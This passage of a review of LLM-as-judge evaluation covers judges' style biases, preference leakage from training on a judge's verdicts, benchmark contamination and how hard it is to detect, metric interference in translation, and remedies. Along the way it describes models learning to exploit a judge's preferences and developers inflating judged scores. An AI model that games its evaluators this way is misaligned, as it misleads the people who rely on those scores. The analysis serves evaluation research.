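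Arena Learning raised knowledge scores but this DPO training did not, perhaps because Arena Learning also had the model imitate answers from much larger chatbots.

Newer judges still have strong style preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown features such as headings and bullet points. Two Google models, a Claude and a Llama strongly preferred markdown, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored only 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four biased judges. The human figure is rough, but the gap is large for most of these judges.

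A judge that is good at finding the right answer can still be misled by style. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three judges. Skywork was the best at picking one answer out of four but the worst on pairs designed to mislead through style, where it got 70.6% right. Another judge, JEV, usually did worse than OpenAI's GPT-6 when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

### Differences in taste

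*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time but agreed with other judges only 76% of the time. The extra disagreement could come from differences in what judges notice or in how much weight they give it. A model trained on one judge's preferences may therefore not do equally well with other judges.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated these two sources by having 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. Judges agreed on 74.0% of overall verdicts and 88.2% of attribute comparisons. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. This last figure excludes two judges that were too sensitive to the order of the answers.

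In one example, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts. All of them found answer B more specific, and all 18 who judged insight consistently found answer A more insightful. But eight judges preferred one answer overall, and eleven preferred the other.

To estimate each judge's priorities, the researchers fitted the model

P(judge *j* prefers A) = σ(*bⱼ* + **w***ⱼ* · **d***ⱼ*),

where **d***ⱼ* records which answer the judge thinks has more of each attribute, **w***ⱼ* contains the weights, *bⱼ* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When they fitted the weights on two halves of a judge's data, the results were nearly the same, with reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986. Between different judges, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.609. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma 4 31B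 put following instructions ahead of correctness.

Some disagreement between judges is about facts rather than taste. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66.0% of the time. But when Cao and colleagues fitted every judge's verdicts to the same set of attribute comparisons, the weights judges gave to the attributes still differed, with a correlation of 0.575.

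A model in training could pick up very different habits from different judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, all with citations, and estimated how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning when the others were held constant. Answers with one standard deviation more citations were 3.5 points less likely to win with human researchers and 12.8 points less likely with Skywork-Critic, a model built for judging. The number of citations made no clear difference with Gemma or Qwen. Those two models strongly preferred longer answers, while the researchers and Skywork-Critic showed no clear preference on length. Training a model on Skywork-Critic's verdicts would therefore strongly reward citing less, and training it on Gemma's would reward writing more. These findings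 are correlations, though, and the researchers could open the cited sources while the model judges could not.

Differences like these change benchmark results. Awuni and colleagues found that altering the mix of model families on a panel of judges changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that represented each family equally.

### Three checks on a gain

A gain from training on a judge's preferences is real to the extent that it also appears with a different judge, with human raters and on tests with checkable answers. An unrelated judge can reveal preferences peculiar to the first one, but not those that most judges share, such as a preference for markdown. Human raters can reveal the shared preferences, though they may miss errors they can't check. Tests with answer keys reveal such errors, but they cover only part of what people want from a chatbot.

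Arena Learning provides results for two of these checks, and its three rounds allow a closer look at the gain.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average of four tests with answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.2% | 5.2% | 57.75 |
| After round 1 | 25.1% | 19.8% | 65.21 |
| After round 2 | 29.9% | 26.3% | 66.82 |
| After round 3 | 34.2% | 31.5% | 68.08 |

The gain remained when the judge changed from Llama 3 70B in training to GPT-4 on the benchmarks. This is a fairly weak test, because the two judges ranked existing models almost identically, with a correlation of 99.26%.

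Scores also rose on the tests with answer keys, but mostly in the first round. Rounds two and three added 9.1 points on AlpacaEval and 11.7 on Arena-Hard, but only 2.9 on the tests with answer keys. Win rates and accuracy are different scales, so we can't calculate from these figures how much of the later gains is inflation.

It is also unclear how much of the knowledge gain came from the judge's choices and how much from simply training on more good answers. Luo and colleagues found that 10,000 training examples selected using the judge's verdicts gave a higher MT-Bench score than 10,000 random ones, 7.23 against 6.77. But they made this comparison only on judged benchmarks, so it does not show how the selection affected knowledge.

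The researchers report no human ratings of the trained model, which would be the most important check here. After round three, the model's AlpacaEval win rate was almost the same as Llama 3 70B's 34.4%, but Llama averaged 74.75 on the tests with answer keys. The smaller model may have written unusually helpful answers for its level of knowledge, or GPT-4's preferences may have inflated its win rate. Some of the 26-point gain on AlpacaEval was real improvement, but nobody can say how much without human ratings.

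Even human ratings would not always settle the question, because people have preferences about style too. In a comparison of eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's human votes had a correlation of only 0.68 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard's correlation with HELM was 0.40. If training makes a chatbot's answers friendlier and better laid out, people may prefer them while accuracy stays the same. That is a real improvement if the benchmark is meant to measure how much people like the answers, but not if it is meant to measure how reliable they are. The three checks can show that this has happened, but not which of the two the benchmark should measure.

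Human ratings give no clear verdict when the raters disagree. One reader in the short-story study preferred the reasoning models' stories in 36.7% of pairs, and another preferred them in 80%. The researchers found no sign of careless grading and concluded that the readers valued different things in a story. Training a model to suit one reader's taste would improve it for that reader and might make it worse for the other.

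## How can each leak be detected and reduced?

A test for one kind of leak can't detect the other. Tests for contamination look for traces of the benchmark's questions in a model's training data or behavior, while tests for objective leakage compare the judge's verdicts with another measure of quality.

### Tests for leaked questions

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for leaked questions. A program cuts each benchmark question into short runs of words, say 13 at a time, and looks for the same runs in the training text. This takes little computation and finds exact copies, but a reworded or translated question may share no long run of words with the original. To find those, a program converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the training passages closest to each question. A person or a language model then decides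 whether any of them contains the same question.

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the model itself. The simplest tests measure the probability the model assigns to the benchmark's text. This tends to be higher for text the model has seen, but also for any predictable text, so some tests compare each question with a reworded version. Another test compares the published order of the questions with shuffled orders, because a model that never saw the benchmark file should not assign a higher probability to the published one. Testers can also give the model the start of a question and ask for the rest, or sample many answers to one question and check whether they are nearly identical.

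These tests work best on exact copies. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) further trained a small open model on text that included questions from SQuAD, a reading test, four times each. Exact copies left the strongest traces, paraphrases weaker ones, and questions with shuffled words the weakest. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that small changes in wording can alter a detection test's result.

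Detection methods have a poor record in practice. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports 335 audits, of which only 201 gave the right answer. One method raised false alarms when the comparison questions came from a different source than the suspect ones. Another needed more text than a benchmark contains. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that ten detection methods become much less reliable on models trained to reason step by step.

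Comparing scores on old and fresh questions avoids these problems because it measures the effect of a leak instead of looking for traces of it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early case from Codeforces, a programming contest site, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none out of ten recent ones. That gap is too large to be chance, but the recent problems may have been harder. The comparison also understates the effect of a leak if training on the leaked questions improves scores on similar new ones.

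### Why a clean record is not enough

A failure to find contamination may only mean that the test was weak. Suppose a model saw a share α of a benchmark's questions, and a test gives each of *m* questions a memorization score. Let *e* be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. The leak then moves the benchmark's average by α*e* standard deviations, while the average itself has a standard error of 1/√*m*. To detect the leak 80% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time, the shift must be about 2.486 standard errors. The smallest detectable share is therefore

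α ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

With *e* = 0.5, a test of all 500 Arena-Hard prompts could reliably detect a leak only if it included at least 22% of them, so a leak of 50 prompts would probably go unnoticed. For MT-Bench's 80 questions, the threshold is 56%.

These figures are rough. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula predicted the required number of questions badly in all nine settings that passed their validity checks, because it relies on an approximation that is inaccurate in small samples. Estimating *e* also requires questions that the model is known to have seen and similar questions it has not seen, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model.

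Even a perfect contamination test would miss a leaked objective. A developer could collect prompts unrelated to Arena-Hard's, have GPT-4.1 answer them, and train a chatbot on the answers. A search of the training data would find no benchmark questions. The chatbot would assign the benchmark's prompts ordinary probabilities and be unable to complete them from memory. It would also do just as well on fresh prompts, because it writes in GPT-4.1's style whatever the question, and that result would look like evidence that the score is sound. All four tests would find no contamination, even though GPT-4.1, as the judge, may be overrating every answer.

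A positive result can mislead too, because memorized prompts hardly change a judged score unless the model has also learned good answers to them.

### Two sets of questions and two judges

A developer can check for both leaks at once by measuring how much training raises the model's scores on the benchmark's questions and on fresh prompts, using both the judge from training and an independent judge for each set. The gains in this table are invented and are in percentage points.

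| Benchmark, training judge | Benchmark, independent judge | Fresh prompts, training judge | Fresh prompts, independent judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | real improvement, or a preference both judges share |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 | leaked questions |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 | leaked objective |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | 8 | both leaks |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | memorized answers chosen to suit the training judge |

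If the gain shrinks on fresh prompts, the benchmark's questions probably leaked, and if it shrinks with the independent judge, the judging preferences probably leaked. In the last row, changing either the prompts or the judge is enough to shrink the gain, which fits a developer who generated many answers to each benchmark question and trained on the ones the training judge rated highest.

A gain can be smaller with the second judge even without a leak, because that judge may be less consistent. If it decides 30% of comparisons at random, a real gain of 20 points appears as 14. The developer can check for this by having both judges grade a second model that improved by training on unrelated data. If that model's gain shrinks just as much, inconsistency is the better explanation.

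People can replace the independent judge and, in mathematics and programming, so can a program that checks answers. Human grades are expensive, and adding a judge's verdicts reduces the number needed only to a limited extent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce that number by more than half.

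The easiest test is to have another model rewrite all the answers in a neutral style, then have the same judge grade them again. If the gain shrinks, style probably accounted for part of it, as it did in the rewriting experiment in *Preference Leakage*. But the rewriting model may also correct or damage the answers, and it adds its own style.

### Judges that resemble the model they grade

A judge from another company may still share preferences with the one used in training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. They measured the resemblance of two models from their answers to multiple-choice questions:

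κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and *c*_exp is what that probability would be if their choices were independent and each model's accuracy stayed the same. For example, two models that each get 60% of four-option questions right would agree about 41% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 65% of the time, κ is about 0.4. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracy implies.

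The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its resemblance to nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges accepted more answers from models that resembled them more closely, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is deserved, because accurate models resemble strong judges. But correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

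Among the 130 models in the study, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This suggests that independent judges are getting harder to find. The study is correlational, and multiple-choice answers don't show writing style, so it can't establish whether judges share preferences for headings or long answers.

### Metric interference in machine translation

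Translation researchers have more direct evidence that a second automated grader can be misleading. Developers in their field use many automatic metrics both to build translation systems and to evaluate them. Pombal and colleagues distinguish two forms of the resulting metric interference. In the direct form, developers use a metric to choose among a system's outputs at test time, much like best-of-*n* sampling with a judge. In the indirect form, the metric affects the model's weights, for example when developers use it to select training data.

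To study the indirect form of interference, researchers trained four versions of Google's Gemma 2B, each on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version learned from a random sample, and each of the other three learned from the examples that a different metric rated highest. Each of these metrics gave its best score to the version trained on its own selection. Most metrics also scored all three above the version trained on the random sample, so the filtering probably helped, but the interference made it hard to tell which filter was best.

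The direct form had a stronger effect. Tower, a translation model, wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and a metric picked one. The table shows results for English to Chinese, where the effects were largest. COMET, xCOMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and chrF counts matching runs of characters.

| How the system chose its translation | COMET | xCOMET | BLEURT | chrF |
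|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 87.27 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET picked | 88.38 | 87.95 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT picked | 87.06 | 87.61 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

When the researchers used COMET to pick translations, its own score rose by 1.16 points and the score from the closely related xCOMET also rose, while chrF fell. These averages don't show which metric is right, so the researchers also looked at single translations. Among those whose chrF score didn't change, COMET's score still rose by almost 2 points on average. Normally, when two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. COMET's scores were also distorted when BLEURT was used to pick, though less so. A comparison with human ratings showed the same kind of distortion. At a 2024 translation competition, a Tower system that used COMET in this way ranked first in all 11 language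 pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

Language-model judges behaved similarly. When the judge Prometheus 2 picked Chinese-to-English translations, the average mark it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, and a second judge, InstructScore, also gave slightly better marks, but scores on the metrics COMET and chrF both fell. A check with InstructScore alone would have appeared to confirm the improvement.

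Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict the compromised metric's score from several other metrics, using translations that no metric influenced. It then predicts the compromised metric's score for the affected system and uses that prediction in place of the actual score. The method needs no human grades.

The researchers tested it on the competition's data by measuring how closely each metric's comparisons of systems matched comparisons made by people, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

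| Metric | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, compromised | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching to xCOMET or MetricX was slightly worse than keeping the compromised metric. MintAdjust made almost no difference across all systems and a small difference among strong ones. A version with different metrics and training data reached 0.8656 on all systems, but it was the best of 18 variants, so some of that gain may be luck. The other metrics are also partly compromised, and the correction inherits any bias they share. A chatbot developer could similarly try to predict the training judge's verdicts from other judges' verdicts, but these experiments cover only translation.

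### New or private questions

Replacing a benchmark's questions regularly, or keeping them secret, makes contamination much less likely. New questions are cheap when a program can select them. Li and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who built Arena-Hard, put the cost of sorting 200,000 user prompts at about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $45 with Llama 3 70B. They also used the same process on a different collection of conversations to produce a 250-prompt benchmark, which ranked models almost as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 91.5%. Each refresh also requires retesting older models, at about $20 each, because scores on different questions are not directly comparable.

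Secret questions can still leak, because the benchmark's operator has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model, and the developer can record them there. Secrecy also makes the results harder to trust. Outsiders cannot rerun the test or look for bad questions, and the operator may have business ties to the companies it ranks.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. They base this approach on the SAT, an American college admission test. The College Board keeps the questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. By contrast, Stanford's HELM publishes everything, and Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep the questions and most of the design private.

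None of this reduces objective leakage if developers know the judge.

### Separate judges for training and testing

Using one judge for training and another for testing prevents the most direct form of objective leakage, and adds little expense beyond running a second judge. The separation has to be strict, because if a developer uses the test judge to choose between versions of a model, that judge's preferences still affect the result.

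Nahhas and colleagues studied systems for ranking children's stories, using Llama 3.1 8B to grade stories for training and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B to grade them for the final evaluation. They never used Yi's grades to train, tune settings or decide when to stop training. They scored each system on how well its top five stories matched Yi's grades, with 1 as a perfect match. Random order scored 0.571. One ranking model trained on Llama's grades scored only 0.577, and the researchers think it had learned Llama's quirks. A second model, trained on the first one's scores, reached 0.771.

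The researchers concede that their setup is "leakage-free" only as an experiment, because the two judges probably learned from some of the same web text and therefore share assumptions about society. The researchers argue that this shared background isn't enough to make the judges agree, since the judges' scores had a correlation of just 0.05 on one outside collection of stories. The correlation was 0.65 on *Moral Stories*, a collection written by people. But two judges can agree because they share a bias, so the higher correlation doesn't show that either matches human opinion.

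The size of the gain is also uncertain. The best model scores 0.200 above random order in the main results but 0.384 above it in the paper's significance test. Each judge failed to give a valid grade for a quarter to a third of the 33,052 stories, and only 54% of the stories had valid grades from both judges. If the judges tended to fail on particular kinds of story, the remaining sample is not representative.

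Using different judges for training and evaluation also does not remove weaknesses that both judges share. The Llama model that nearly matched o3 on Arena-Hard was rated by GPT-4.1, even though it had never trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts.

### Panels and hidden judges

Averaging scores across a panel of judges reduces the effect of any one judge's preferences. If one of nine judges overrates a model by 9 points and the others score it fairly, the panel's average is only 1 point too high. But averaging does not reduce a preference that all nine share.

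Kohli measured how much judges share by testing nine of them from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *k* judges are worth

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would be expected to fail together on less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

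The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3 32B, scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel. This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires human labels. The average judge was right only 67.5% of the time, so a panel is still more likely to be right than a judge chosen at random.

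Other panels have done better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helps more than adding another prompt. On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The pair's ranking correlated at 96.5% with human votes, compared with 93.2% and 95.2% for each judge alone, and showed less bias towards the judges' own families. Neither study trained a model against the panel, and in Zhou's mathematics experiment a panel of three families still accepted more than half of the later wrong answers.

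A benchmark could also hide its judge or draw one at random. Truong and colleagues review economic theory that supports this. In one model, by Ederer and colleagues, an employer announces two possible ways of weighting performance measures and picks one at random, so workers have to spread their effort across all the measures. This can work better than any open scheme if the workers dislike risk and know more than the employer about which measures they are good at. By analogy, developers facing an unknown judge would have less reason to tune a model to one judge's preferences.

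These results are theoretical and do not involve language models as judges. Hiding the judge also prevents others from reproducing the scores, and developers who submit often enough could work out many of its preferences. Secrecy does not help against weaknesses that most judges share.

### Correcting for length and style

Arena-Hard can correct for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of model *m* beating the baseline *b* becomes

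P(*m* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ₘ* − β*_b* + **γ** · **s**)).

Here **s** is the difference between the two answers in length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists, and **γ** is the estimated effect of each difference on the judge. The corrected score uses only the strengths β, as if both answers had the same style. The correction requires no new verdicts and almost no extra computation.

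To test it, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers.

| Instruction | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use no markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the uncorrected score by 9 points, and the correction removed the whole advantage. It may also overcorrect. Extra markdown barely helped the model, but its corrected score was almost 7 points lower than that of the version without instructions. This is probably because the correction subtracts the average benefit of a feature, even from a model that did not benefit. In the same way, it can penalize an answer that needed to be long.

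The correction covers only the features that someone chose to measure, so a model can still learn a judge's taste in tone, structure or confident wording. Even with the correction, the Llama model trained on a judge's scores won about nine in ten creative-writing comparisons.

### Calibrating the judge against people

A more general correction estimates a judge's bias from human verdicts. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4 such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. They defined its error bias as

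(share of the student's losses that GPT-4 called wins) − (share of the student's wins that GPT-4 called losses),

where people decide the true wins and losses. If GPT-4 wrongly favored the student in 30% of the first group and wrongly rejected it in 12% of the second, the error bias would be 18 points. The researchers then tried five remedies.

| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No change | 17.8 |
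| Different instructions to the judge | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores using a held-out set, made a large difference to error bias. Paraphrasing did not help, although removing style had nearly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini in the earlier experiment. The leakage score compares two judges with each other, while error bias compares one judge with people, so rewriting can bring two judges closer together without bringing either closer to human opinion.

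A judge with a low error bias can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that wrongly favors the student in 30% of the student's losses and wrongly rejects it in 30% of its wins has an error bias of zero. The results cover one judge and a few early chatbots, and the researchers call them preliminary. A correction fitted to those chatbots may not work for a model that has since learned to exploit the judge in a new way, so the held-out set would need regular updates.

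### Disclosing who taught the model

Testers can choose an independent judge only if they know which models influenced a chatbot's training. Developers could publish the name and version of every model that wrote training answers, labeled preferences or supplied rewards, and of any judge used to help choose the final version. Leaderboards could then show this information beside each score and mark scores given by a related judge.

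At present, these leaks mostly can't be detected or reduced. Li and colleagues looked for preference leakage on real leaderboards and found it hard to detect because few developers document which models they distilled. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests for contamination cannot yet replace open records of the training data.

Publishing a list of models costs little money, but it may reveal methods a developer wants to keep from competitors. Even an honest list may be incomplete, since a developer who distills an open model may not know which models taught it. Outsiders could check some claims with a classifier like the one that recognized student models by their answers, though that classifier had to choose among only three candidates. Disclosure does not lower an inflated score, and it doesn't help if every available judge shares the preference the model has learned.
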